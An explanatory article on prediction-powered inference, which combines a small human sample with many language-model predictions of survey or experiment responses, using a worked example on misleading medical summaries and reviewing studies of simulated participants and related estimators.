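# Prediction-powered inference: combining simulated and human participants

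## Why simulated participants need human data beside them

Prediction-powered inference is a family of statistical methods that combines a few real measurements with many predictions from a model. The real measurements correct errors in the predictions, the predictions add precision, and the resulting confidence interval keeps its usual coverage guarantee. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named the approach in 2023. Econometricians had worked since at least the 1990s on the underlying idea of checking an imperfect measure against a better one in a small sample and adjusting for the difference.

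Social scientists have since adopted these methods to study people, using a large language model to make the predictions. The researcher describes a person to the model (age, education, politics, perhaps that person's answers to earlier surveys), gives it the question or message that a real participant would see, and asks how such a person would respond. This simulated participant is also called a "silicon sample" or, when the model receives one particular individual's records, a "digital twin". In a mixed-subjects design, researchers treat human answers as the standard and add simulated ones as extra, possibly informative observations.

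Because simulated participants cost almost nothing, researchers have often tried using them without human participants. Their studies show how well this works and where it fails.

### A running case

Suppose a team wants to study short summaries of medical research that are accurate sentence by sentence but leave readers with the wrong idea of how well a treatment works. The team wants to know what share of adult readers such summaries mislead. Each participant reads one summary and then answers a question about what the research found. The participant's answer, Y, is coded as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The team can pay 200 participants. It can also query a language model 10,000 times, each time describing one reader and one summary, and record the model's prediction, f, of that reader's answer.

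The *estimand* is the quantity the team wants to know, here the share of all adult readers who would answer wrongly. The team can't observe this share directly and must estimate it. If 60 of the 200 participants answer wrongly, the human-only estimate is 30%.

A different 200 people would have produced a slightly different number, perhaps 27% or 33%. *Variance* measures how much an estimate varies from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Bias* is the estimate's average error over endless repetitions of the same study. If the team recruited only nurses, who understand medical summaries better than most people, its estimate would be too low however many nurses took part.

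A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated from the estimate's variance. For a share p from n people, the usual 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which here gives 30% plus or minus 6.4 points, or roughly 24% to 36%. The 95% refers to *coverage*, meaning that if the team repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true share. An interval labeled 95% that actually has 50% coverage is worse than a wide interval with correct coverage, because readers will trust the label.

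Suppose the team skips the 200 people and treats the predictions as human answers. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate. If 4,000 of the 10,000 predictions predict a wrong answer, the estimate is 40%, and the same formula gives an interval of plus or minus one point. That looks six times as precise as the human study, but the formula accounts only for variance in the model's output. It doesn't account for bias, which is any gap between the model's average answer and the public's.

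The damage gets worse as the team spends more. Suppose that the model is very good, and its predictions average 40% where the truth is 39%. The following figures come straight from the normal approximation behind the interval:

| Queries to the model | 95% interval, plus or minus | Actual coverage when the bias is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | almost 0% |

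Querying the model more times narrows the confidence interval, but the interval stays centered on the wrong number. The survey firm Verasight, which sells access to human respondents and so has an interest in the result, saw this in practice. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

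*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The *prediction correlation*, written rho, is the correlation between f and Y over the same cases. It measures whether the model tends to predict a wrong answer for the readers who in fact give one. It is easy to confuse with the correlation between predicted and actual *effects* across many experiments, which appears in most headlines on this subject.

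### How close simulation comes on its own

The best-known evidence in favour of simulation comes from experiments in which different groups of people read different messages and then answer the same questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. All were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, simulated how a representative set of Americans would answer under each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data.

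*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with the archive now at 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that GPT-4 matched the pooled forecasts of humans and that the strong correlation held for open-weight models too, but that the predictions overestimated the size of effects throughout. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, puts the inflation at about a factor of two.

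A forecast with a correlation of 0.85 can still be wrong by a factor of two because correlation does not depend on scale. If three messages really move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 but every prediction is twice the true effect. A team relying on these predictions would pick the best message but be misled about whether any of the messages works well enough to matter. The correlations were lower in a second archive of harder material, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions side by side), though pooled expert forecasters did no better there.

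A second body of evidence compares simulated results with those of the original studies. Cui and colleagues reran 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management with simulated participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that, depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Among the effects that had not been significant in people, up to 83% were significant in the simulations, again depending on the model. *The AI interviewer* gives another account, with 154 experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a warning label helps older readers but not younger ones.

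The 81% has had more attention than the 83%, but the two should be read together. If 50 of 100 candidate effects are real and both upper figures apply, simulation flags about 40 of the real effects and about 41 of the absent ones as significant. A significant result therefore leaves the odds that an effect is real about even, as they were before the simulation. A well-run human experiment with the customary threshold flags an absent effect 5% of the time. The two maxima may come from different models, and some effects that were not significant in people may be real, since the original samples may have been too small to detect them. Even so, it would take an implausible number of missed effects to explain the 83%. It is more likely that, as the table above shows, almost any difference in the model's output will pass a significance test when there are thousands of uniform answers per condition.

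GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may have closed the gap. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the first half of 2026. The design, described in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), gave the model many advantages. The researchers built one digital twin for each member of Pew's panel who had answered one of three surveys, which had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 respondents. Each twin's prompt contained the panelist's demographic details and past votes, 71 answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes, and a short commentary on the person that a second model had written in the role of a social scientist. The twin then took the survey one question at a time, in the same language and question order as its human counterpart, and could see its own earlier answers.

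In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the simulated percentages missed the human ones by 12 points on average over nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. For example, 3% of the simulated participants, or twins, said they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of adults. Pew notes that asking a model for the population's percentage usually comes closer than averaging individual twins, but the researchers chose twins because a poll needs answers that they can break down by age, race or party. They ran the model on its low reasoning setting, and most questions were political, so the errors might be smaller or larger with a different setting or subject. The misses followed no pattern that would let a pollster predict which questions to distrust. On the cost of living, for instance, the twins overstated people's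 worry about healthcare and greatly understated their worry about electricity.

The same test also showed that simulated participants disagree with one another less than real people do, a problem that averages hide. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), for example, 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, against 42% of real adults. Uniform answers have low variance, so they produce a narrow interval. The standard formula applied to 3,000 answers like these would give 98%, plus or minus half a point.

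The team with the medical summaries would need its model to predict one person's reaction to one piece of text, which looks harder still. A study in *Scientific Reports* from September 2026 had 27 models guess how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 mock social media posts. The guesses were right 70.7% of the time, as the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reports in *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*. But some reactions, such as sharing a post, were much rarer than others, so always betting on the most frequent answers would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a follow-up where the only choices were "like" and "dislike", the best models reached a Matthews coefficient of about 0.29. For two yes-or-no variables that coefficient is the ordinary correlation, so it directly measures rho for reactions to text. A correlation of 0.29 is clearly better than chance, but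 it leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation between reactions unexplained. It does not conflict with the 0.85 from the American archive, which came from the different task of forecasting which message moves a crowd further.

### When accurate predictions still give a wrong answer

Suppose a far better model guessed each reader's answer correctly nine times out of ten. Whether the team could safely use its predictions alone would still depend on how the remaining errors were distributed.

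Suppose the team now asks whether these summaries mislead readers over 60 more often than younger ones. Half of all readers are over 60, and the summaries actually mislead 35% of the older group and 25% of the younger, a gap of 10 points. The model has learned a stereotype that older people are gullible. Among every 100 older readers, it correctly marks the 35 who are misled and wrongly adds 10 more. Among every 100 younger readers, it misses 10 of the 25 who are misled.

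| | True share misled | Model's share misled | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers over 60 | 35% | 45% | 90% |
| Younger readers | 25% | 15% | 90% |
| All readers | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 30 points | |

Accuracy is 90% in each group and the overall share is exactly right, but the estimated gap between the groups is three times its true size. A regression, the standard tool for relating an outcome to people's characteristics (*covariates*), would give this inflated gap as the coefficient on age. The gap is inflated because the errors correlate with age. In general, when accuracy is *a* in both groups, the estimated gap can be off by as much as 2(1 − *a*), which is 20 points at 90% accuracy.

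Smaller differences in error between groups can also do harm. If the model overstated the share by only 1.5 points among older readers and understated it by 1.5 among younger ones, it would inflate the gap from 10 points to 13. With 10,000 queries, the 95% interval around the gap would then contain the true value in only about 9% of repeated studies. Errors that favour neither group also cause bias. Flipping one answer in ten at random raises the overall share from 30% to 34% and shrinks the gap between the groups from 10 points to 8.

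Pew's results include a real example of the first kind. The twins of Democrats closely matched real Democrats' approval of President Trump, but the twins of Republicans overstated Republicans' approval. In January 2026, 7% of Democratic twins and 88% of Republican twins approved, compared with 6% and 72% of the people themselves (Pew Research Center, *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions*, 2026). Regressing the twins' approval on party would have given a partisan gap of 81 points instead of 66. By April, real approval had fallen from 37% to 34%, with the steepest decline among Republicans. The twins' approval stayed at 46%, so a study that used them to measure change over time would have found none.

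The evidence so far gives researchers little reason to expect that they can learn once and for all which groups a model misjudges and correct for it. According to Bickley, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for Republican samples on the *Nature* archive. In Pew's surveys, the average error was larger for Republicans (16.1 points) than for Democrats (13.6). In both cases the model was more accurate for white respondents than for some other groups, including Black respondents in Pew's data, but the party with the larger error changed with the model and the material.

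### What model output would need in order to stand alone

In *Large Language Models*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) try to specify exactly when a researcher may rely on a language model's output. They treat the model as a black box because, they argue, its size, secret training data and constant revision rule out the usual kind of statistical analysis. They distinguish prediction, such as forecasting a share price from a news headline, from estimation, where the researcher wants a population quantity and uses the model to measure something that would otherwise take expensive human effort. They class simulating survey respondents as estimation, and the team's question about misleading summaries is also estimation.

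Prediction requires what Ludwig and colleagues call no training leakage, meaning that the material used to test the model must not overlap with its training data. Otherwise a good score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. This condition is hard to meet because companies seldom disclose what they train on, and Ludwig and colleagues found signs that models had trained on standard economic datasets. The remedy is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on documents from after its training ended. Hewitt and colleagues made a similar check by reporting separately on unpublished experiments, and GPT-4's strong results on these are good evidence that it was not merely reproducing memorised results.

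Estimation requires more than avoiding leakage. A population mean or a regression coefficient is a function of certain averages, called moments, and the plug-in estimate is correct only if the model's errors leave those averages unchanged. For the share of misled readers, f − Y must average zero. For a comparison by age, (f − Y)W must also average zero, where W is 1 for readers over 60 and 0 for everyone else. Each further covariate adds another condition. In the example above, the first average is exactly zero and the second is 0.05, so the overall share was right but the age gap was wrong. A model may therefore suit one estimand and not another in the same dataset.

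A model's good performance on other tasks is weak evidence that the condition holds, because language models do not generalise from one task to the next as people do. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably work out (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)x + 31. In their applications to finance and political economy, switching between reasonable-looking models and prompt wordings changed the size, significance and even the sign of coefficients, and without human measurements nobody could tell which results to believe.

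The remaining option is to check the model against people in the setting of interest, but checking once and then simulating freely can require far more people than the team has. Suppose the model and the reader disagree in three cases out of ten, with errors that cancel on average. With 200 people, the team can estimate the model's bias to within about 7.6 points either way, so a check that found no difference could still miss a bias of several points. Establishing that the bias is below one point would take some 11,500 people. Measuring the share of misled readers directly to the same one-point precision, without a model, takes about 8,100. If the model is right nine times in ten, certifying it takes about 3,800 people, which is fewer than direct measurement needs but still nineteen times as many as the team has.

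Hullman and colleagues reach a similar verdict about what they call validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks and then let it replace them on related ones. They consider it unsuitable for confirmatory research, meaning studies that test a stated hypothesis, because the supporting evidence, though much of it looks impressive, doesn't rule out systematic error in the next study. In one study, digital twins built from long interviews with 1,000 people predicted their answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, judge that simulation on its own can "sometimes approximate human behavior" but is unreliable.

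The 200 people can do a smaller job, which is to estimate the model's average error. The team can then subtract this estimate and widen the interval to account for its uncertainty. Ludwig and colleagues write that simulated subjects used this way can amplify a sample of human answers without fully replacing it.

### Where simulation alone is useful

Simulated participants can still help researchers decide what to study. A team can run a planned study on them to check whether the instructions are easy to misunderstand, get a first indication of an effect's direction, or choose a few designs out of many to test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this approach simulate-then-validate. At this stage the alternative is a hunch, and a wrong answer wastes a slot in a pilot, which is much less harmful than a false finding.

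The record on experimental effects supports using models to rank candidates, because ranking needs only correlation, and a uniform twofold exaggeration leaves the order unchanged. If the team with the medical summaries had thirty possible rewordings and money to test three, GPT-4's performance on the 70 experiments would be a good reason to let a model choose the three. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested several such uses on their archives, including pilot testing, choosing interventions, and identifying published effects that need replication. According to Bickley's account, the average of model and human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. The German newspaper taz notes in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (2026) that human forecasters exaggerated the effects in much the same way. The same ability could also be used to cause harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested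 whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination, and a model that refuses to write such a post may still help someone choose the most damaging one from a set of existing posts.

A careless simulated pilot does the most harm when researchers use it to choose the size of a human study. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a simulation doubles the true effect and the team relies on it, they will recruit a quarter of the people they need. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have a chance of about 29%.

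## Computing the estimate and its interval

The team with the medical summaries has the model predict the answer of each of the 200 participants, so it has both a human answer Y and a prediction f for each person. These 200 people are the *paired sample*. The team then describes 2,000 more readers to the model, each with a summary, and collects only predictions. These cases are the *prediction-only sample*. The paired sample has size n = 200, and the prediction-only sample has size N = 2,000.

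As before, 60 of the 200 people (30%) answer wrongly. The model predicts a wrong answer for 80 of them (40%) and for 42% of the 2,000 others. The correlation between its predictions and the people's answers is about 0.5, which is what a split like this one would produce:

| | Model predicts a wrong answer | Model predicts a right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers wrongly | 46 | 14 | 60 |
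| Person answers rightly | 34 | 106 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The model is assumed to be correct for 152 of 200 people. This is generous, since the best models in the Serbian study of social media posts reached a correlation of only about 0.29.

### Adding a correction to the average prediction

The simplest way to combine the two samples is to start from the average prediction and correct it by the average error:

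estimate = (average of f over the N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n people)

The correction, called the *rectifier*, is the mean of Y − f in the paired sample. Y − f is 1 for the 14 people wrongly predicted to answer correctly, −1 for the 34 wrongly predicted to fail, and 0 for everyone else. The rectifier is (14 − 34)/200 = −0.10, and the estimate is 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed this estimator for a mean in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, but they define the rectifier as f − Y and subtract it.

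The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Over many repetitions of the study, the average prediction averages out to E(f), the mean prediction in the whole population, and the rectifier averages out to E(Y) − E(f). Their sum is E(Y), the true share of misled readers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same argument for opinion surveys. If the model predicted a wrong answer for everybody, the average prediction would be 1, the rectifier would be 0.30 − 1 = −0.70, and the sum would be 0.30, the same as the human-only estimate. The argument assumes that both samples are random draws from the same population and that the model has not learned from the 200 answers.

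An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, so the next step is the variance. The average prediction and the rectifier come from separate, independently drawn samples, which means that their variances add:

variance = var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N

For a yes-or-no variable with share p the variance is p(1 − p), so var(Y) = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and var(f) = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. (The 42% in the prediction-only sample would give 0.2436, which changes nothing that matters.) The covariance of Y and f, a measure of how far they move together, is the correlation times the two standard deviations: 0.5 × 0.458 × 0.490 = 0.112. The variance of the error is then

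var(Y − f) = var(Y) + var(f) − 2 cov(Y, f) = 0.21 + 0.24 − 0.2245 = 0.2255

Dividing each variance by its sample size, adding the results and taking the square root gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to sampling. It is √(0.2255/200 + 0.24/2,000) = 0.0353, or 3.5 points. The standard error of the human-only estimate is √(0.21/200) = 0.0324, or 3.2 points, so the team's interval is wider than it would have been without the model, even though the team paid for 2,200 queries.

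This happens because the method replaces the variance of the answers with the variance of the errors, which is slightly larger here (0.2255 against 0.21). A model that is right three times out of four still makes enough mistakes, in both directions, to add noise. For the method to narrow the interval, rho must exceed half of (1 + n/N) times the ratio of the standard deviation of f to that of Y, which is 0.59 in the running case.

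### Choosing how much the predictions count

Nothing forces the team to take the predictions at full strength. In a follow-up to the original paper, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a tuning weight, written lambda:

estimate = (average of Y over n) + lambda × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

When lambda is 0, this is the human-only estimate, and when lambda is 1, it is the original method with its terms reordered. The bracket is the difference between the model's averages over two random samples, so its expected value is zero. Any fixed lambda therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the team can choose the value that makes the interval narrowest.

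The bracket shows whether the 200 people happen to be unusual. The model predicted fewer wrong answers among them (40%) than among the 2,000 others (42%). If its predictions are at all informative, these 200 are probably a little harder to mislead than average, so the team should adjust its 30% upward. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the predictions track the answers.

To find the best lambda, write the estimate as the average of Y − lambda × f over the paired sample plus lambda times the average of f over the prediction-only sample. Its variance is

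(var(Y) − 2 lambda cov(Y, f) + lambda² var(f))/n + lambda² var(f)/N

This is a parabola in lambda. Setting its slope to zero gives

−2 cov(Y, f)/n + 2 lambda var(f)(1/n + 1/N) = 0

and multiplying through by n and solving gives

best lambda = cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) var(f))

Substituting this value back into the variance, and using the fact that cov(Y, f)² = rho² var(Y) var(f), leaves

smallest variance = (var(Y)/n) × (1 − rho² × N/(n + N))

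The factor var(Y)/n is the variance of the human-only estimate. The factor after it can't exceed 1, so with the right lambda the predictions never increase the variance. The reduction depends on the square of rho, so at a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of predictions removes only a quarter of the variance.

For the running case, the best lambda is 0.112/(1.1 × 0.24) = 0.43, and the smallest variance is 0.00105 × (1 − 0.25 × 2,000/2,200) = 0.00081, a standard error of 0.0285. The estimate is 0.30 + 0.43 × 0.02 = 0.309. All three intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

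| Method | lambda | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 30.0% | 3.24 points | 23.6% to 36.4% |
| Original prediction-powered | 1 | 32.0% | 3.53 points | 25.1% to 38.9% |
| Tuned | 0.43 | 30.9% | 2.85 points | 25.3% to 36.4% |

The tuned interval is about 12% narrower than the human-only one, and the untuned interval is about 9% wider. The plug-in estimate would be 42%, and its interval, from 39.8% to 44.2%, would lie entirely above the other three intervals.

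Because the variance is a parabola in lambda with its minimum at the best lambda, any weight between zero and twice that value gives a lower variance than ignoring the model. Here that range ends at 0.85, which leaves the team plenty of room for error, but the original method's weight of 1 is outside it and gives a higher variance than ignoring the model. The best lambda can also be negative, if the model tends to predict wrong answers for people who answer correctly. Once the team knows the sign, a negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one.

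In practice the team has to estimate the covariance from the same 200 people, which adds error that matters when few people answered. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that using the estimated lambda loses no precision in large samples. In their simulations, they drew answers from a normal distribution and made predictions by adding noise to them, with 10,000 prediction-only cases. When the noise had twice the standard deviation of the answers, the errors had four times the variance of the answers, which made the untuned interval at least twice as wide as the human-only one. The tuned interval stayed close to the human-only one. When the noise and answers had equal variance, the untuned method did not improve on the human-only estimate, while tuning removed nearly half of the variance. They write in the abstract that their intervals "always improve" on human-only ones, which is fair for large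 samples as long as rho is not zero.

### Coefficients and medians

The same correction works for the mean, which is the easiest case, and for any other quantity that solves an *estimating equation*, a condition that some average must equal zero. The mean is the number theta for which Y − theta averages zero. The median is the number for which the share of answers at or below it, minus one half, is zero. Regression coefficients solve several such equations at once. Write g(Y, theta) for the quantity that must average zero. The procedure then has three steps.

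1. For a candidate theta, average g(f, theta) over the N prediction-only cases.
2. Over the n people, average the difference g(Y, theta) − g(f, theta), and add it to the result of step 1.
3. Find the theta for which the sum is zero.

The proof is the same as for the mean, with g in place of Y. Step 2 produces a rectifier for the equation, so each estimand needs its own rectifier. Multiplying the predictions' share by lambda works as before.

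The stereotyping model predicted that 45% of readers over 60 and 15% of younger readers were misled, when the true shares were 35% and 25%. Fitting the regression Y = a + bW, where W is again 1 for readers over 60 and 0 for younger ones, requires that Y − a − bW and (Y − a − bW)W both average zero. If half of each sample is over 60 and the samples match the population exactly, the rectifiers are −10 points for the older readers and +10 for the younger ones, and b is (45 − 10) − (15 + 10) = 10 points, which is the true gap. A team that corrected only the overall share would find a rectifier of zero and keep reporting a gap of 30 points, however many people it recruited.

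The correction for the gap also improves precision in this example, because the model is right nine times in ten. Its errors have a variance of 0.09 within each age group, far less than the variance of the answers. With 100 people and 1,000 predictions per group, the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points even without tuning, which gives an interval of 10 plus or minus 9.1. With only the 200 people's answers, the interval would be 10 plus or minus 12.6, which includes zero.

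For a median, suppose that the team also asks each reader how many patients in 100 the treatment helps. For each candidate value it computes the share of answers at or below that value and corrects it:

| Candidate value | Predictions at or below it (N = 2,000) | Human answers at or below it (n = 200) | Predictions at or below it (n = 200) | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 38% | 30% | 39% |
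| 36 | 41% | 48% | 39% | 50% |
| 40 | 46% | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| 45 | 53% | 58% | 51% | 60% |

The estimated median is 36, where the corrected share is 50%. The interval contains every candidate whose corrected share is within 1.96 standard errors of 50%. If the human answer and the prediction fall on opposite sides of 36 for a quarter of the people, the standard error at 36 is about 3.6 points. The team therefore keeps every value with a corrected share between about 43% and 57%, which includes 36 and 40 but not 30 or 45. Other quantiles work the same way, with 10% or 90% in place of 50%.

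Angelopoulos and colleagues built all their confidence sets by testing candidate values one at a time. With a logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, this means testing every combination of coefficients on a grid, which becomes unworkable beyond two or three coefficients. *PPI++* avoids the grid by solving the corrected equations for the coefficients, which a computer does quickly, and putting error bars around the solution. The error bars depend on how sharply the equations respond to a change in the coefficients (H), how much the predictions' terms vary (V1), and how much the human terms vary after the correction (V2). The covariance of the coefficients is H⁻¹((n/N) V1 + V2)H⁻¹, divided by n. For a mean, H is 1, V1 is lambda² var(f) and V2 is var(Y − lambda f), which gives the variance derived above.

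In regressions, a lambda outside the range from 0 to 1 can make the corrected problem hard to solve. Angelopoulos and colleagues either clip lambda to that range or take a single adjustment step from a solution with a safe lambda, and they found little difference between the two. They choose lambda to minimise the sum of the variances of all the coefficients, but a researcher who cares about only one coefficient, such as the age gap, would do better to minimise that coefficient's variance alone.

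### Two close relatives

Political scientists and economists arrived at nearly the same correction for a different use of language models, which is labelling documents. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. The researcher has a whole collection of documents with model-made labels, chooses some at random for experts to read, and knows the probability with which each document was chosen. From the expert labels the researcher trains a further model, g, that predicts the expert's label from the language model's label and anything else known about the document. The researcher then gives every document a substitute outcome:

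g, plus (Y − g)/(probability of being chosen) if an expert read the document

and runs the intended regression on the substitutes. To keep g from having seen the answers that it is tested on, the researcher trains it on some of the expert-read documents and applies it to the others, then rotates, a procedure known as cross-fitting.

In the medical case, the 200 people take the place of the experts. They make up 200 of the 2,200 cases, so the error in g's prediction for each person is multiplied by 11. From the split at the start of this section, g would estimate a 57.5% chance of being misled (46 of 80) for readers the model predicts will be misled, and 11.7% (14 of 120) for the rest. A misled reader in the first group would get a substitute outcome of 0.575 + 11 × 0.425 = 5.25, although a real outcome can only be 0 or 1. The average over all 2,200 cases is still about 31%, the same as the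 tuned estimate. The two agree because g has already shrunk the model's yes-or-no predictions towards what the people actually did, as lambda does in the other method.

Egami and colleagues tested their estimator on 18 datasets. In one, on misinformation, a language model agreed with the correct labels 77.6% of the time. Without correction, its labels missed the true share of misinformation by 9 points on average, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true share in 0.6% of repetitions. With 100 expert labels and the correction, coverage was 96.2% and the typical miss was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a hate speech task where the model was right only 36% of the time, coverage was still good, but the typical miss fell only from 3.7 points to 3.6. The correction therefore kept coverage good at every level of model accuracy, but improved precision only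 when the model was good. These gains are probably at the high end of what simulated participants can offer, since labelling a document is a different task from predicting a stranger's reaction to it. Hullman and colleagues, who class such methods as "statistical calibration", also expect that the gains may be modest, because human behaviour varies so much.

Ludwig and colleagues present the correction as two regressions. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the covariates in the large sample, regresses the model's errors (f − Y) on the same covariates in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. For the stereotyping model, the age gap is 30 points and the error gap is 20, so the corrected gap is 10. Their printed formula has a plus sign, but they describe a subtraction in the text, which is correct given how they define the error. For a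 linear regression, this is the three-step recipe with lambda at 1, apart from small differences in how each sample's covariates enter.

Without a lambda, the two-regression version can be less precise than an estimate from the human data alone. Ludwig and colleagues give the condition under which it is more precise. When the validation sample is small and predictions are plentiful, the condition is roughly that the model's errors vary less than the human answers do. The running case narrowly fails this condition. Ludwig and colleagues also point out that, without human data, a researcher could keep trying prompts until one produced a pleasing result. After the correction, the estimate targets the same quantity whichever prompt or model is used, so a bad prompt widens the interval instead of producing a false finding.

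### Fifty years of the same formula

Survey statisticians have used the prediction-powered estimate of a mean since the 1970s. In a national survey, the statistician often has a register listing everyone's age, sex and region, and predicts each person's answer from these. The estimate is the average prediction plus the average error among the people interviewed. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this *difference estimator* in 1976. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the two formulas are identical, and matches the tuned version to another survey method, the *generalized regression estimator*, in which lambda is the slope from a regression of Y on f.

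That slope, cov(Y, f)/var(f), lacks the factor 1 + n/N in the formula for the best lambda, and in the running case it is 0.47 instead of 0.43. The two estimates still agree because the survey statistician's register includes the people interviewed. Averaging the predictions over all 2,200 cases instead of the 2,000 divides the gap between that average and the paired sample's by the same factor. This can cause confusion when reading the literature, because some papers count the paired sample in N and others don't.

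A more important difference is that classical survey work fits the predictive model to the sample itself. If age and region turn out to be useless, the fitted model predicts roughly the same answer for everyone, which does no harm to the estimate. This is why, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) reports, the variance with a poor predictor approaches that of an estimate from the sample alone. A language model is not fitted to the sample, and it makes confident, varied predictions whether or not they are accurate. In the running case, the standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 from the sample alone. Tuning therefore matters much more for simulated participants than it did for the census office.

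The same idea appears in two other fields. People who run computer simulations use *control variates*. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they track a second, correlated quantity whose true average they know, and adjust the estimate according to how far the second quantity's average in their runs differs from the true one. With an unlimited number of predictions, the tuned estimator is a control variate, and its variance formula reduces to the textbook factor 1 − rho². Biostatisticians developed *augmented inverse-probability weighting* in the 1990s for studies in which some patients' outcomes are missing. In a mixed-subjects study, the human answers to the 2,000 prediction-only cases are missing by design. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the weighting method amounts to setting lambda at 1/(1 + n/N), here 0.91, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes the original prediction-powered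 estimator as a special case of the weighting method. In the running case, setting lambda at 0.91 gives a standard error of 3.35 points, which is still worse than ignoring the model.

Mozer writes that the prediction-powered literature has not fully acknowledged how much it draws on survey sampling. The original paper's related work section did name the difference estimator and credit the survey literature for it. The criticism applies more to *PPI++*, because it says that survey methods handle only simple estimands and do not use machine learning. By then, survey statisticians had used regression trees and other machine learning methods as the predictive model.

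In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues went beyond the mean with one recipe for every estimand that minimises a convex loss, a bowl-shaped measure of misfit. It covers means, medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Earlier work on correcting machine-made labels, by Wang and others in 2020, had assumed a particular statistical relationship between the predictions and the true answers. The new recipe needs no such assumption and treats the predictor as a black box trained by someone else on other data. The original paper also included intervals that hold exactly in small samples, not just approximately in large ones, and covered some cases in which the two samples come from different populations. Mozer credits the newer literature with making lambda an explicit tuning parameter, which also shows whether the predictions are helping, and with software that applied researchers can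 use. These additions make the method practical for a team that wants a median or a logistic regression from a language model's predictions.

### How close the estimator comes to the best possible

In a June 2026 preprint, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) examine whether another formula could give a more precise estimate from the same data than the original, untuned method. They first prove that for any fixed predictor, good or bad, the estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow, and its errors follow a normal distribution. They then derive the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator could achieve with the same data and no assumptions about the shape of the population. This minimum is called the *semiparametric efficiency bound*.

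The untuned method reaches the floor under a condition that Lee and Kim call score calibration. For a mean, the prediction for each case must equal the true average answer of everyone who fits the case's description, so the model does not have to predict each person's answer correctly. If X describes a reader and a summary, and 35% of the readers who fit X would answer wrongly, then the prediction f must be 0.35.

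Despite this result, the original method does not always make the best use of the predictions it receives. In the running case, the predictions are far from calibrated, and the method does worse than using the people's answers alone. The lowest achievable variance also depends on what X includes. It would fall if the team told the model more about each reader, such as their earlier survey answers.

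Lee and Kim leave the tuned version for future work, but the formula for its variance shows that it reaches the floor when rho is as high as any prediction based on X could make it. This requires only that the predictions be a straight-line function of the true averages. *PPI++* stated a similar condition in 2023. A model that exaggerated every difference between readers twofold, as GPT-4 did with the effects in the *Nature* archive, would lose nothing, because lambda would halve the differences. Lee and Kim simplify the variance for a mean to var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n, with the paired sample counted in N, but this is exact only if the model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. For the running case, the simplified formula gives a standard error of 3.52 points instead of the correct 3.35.

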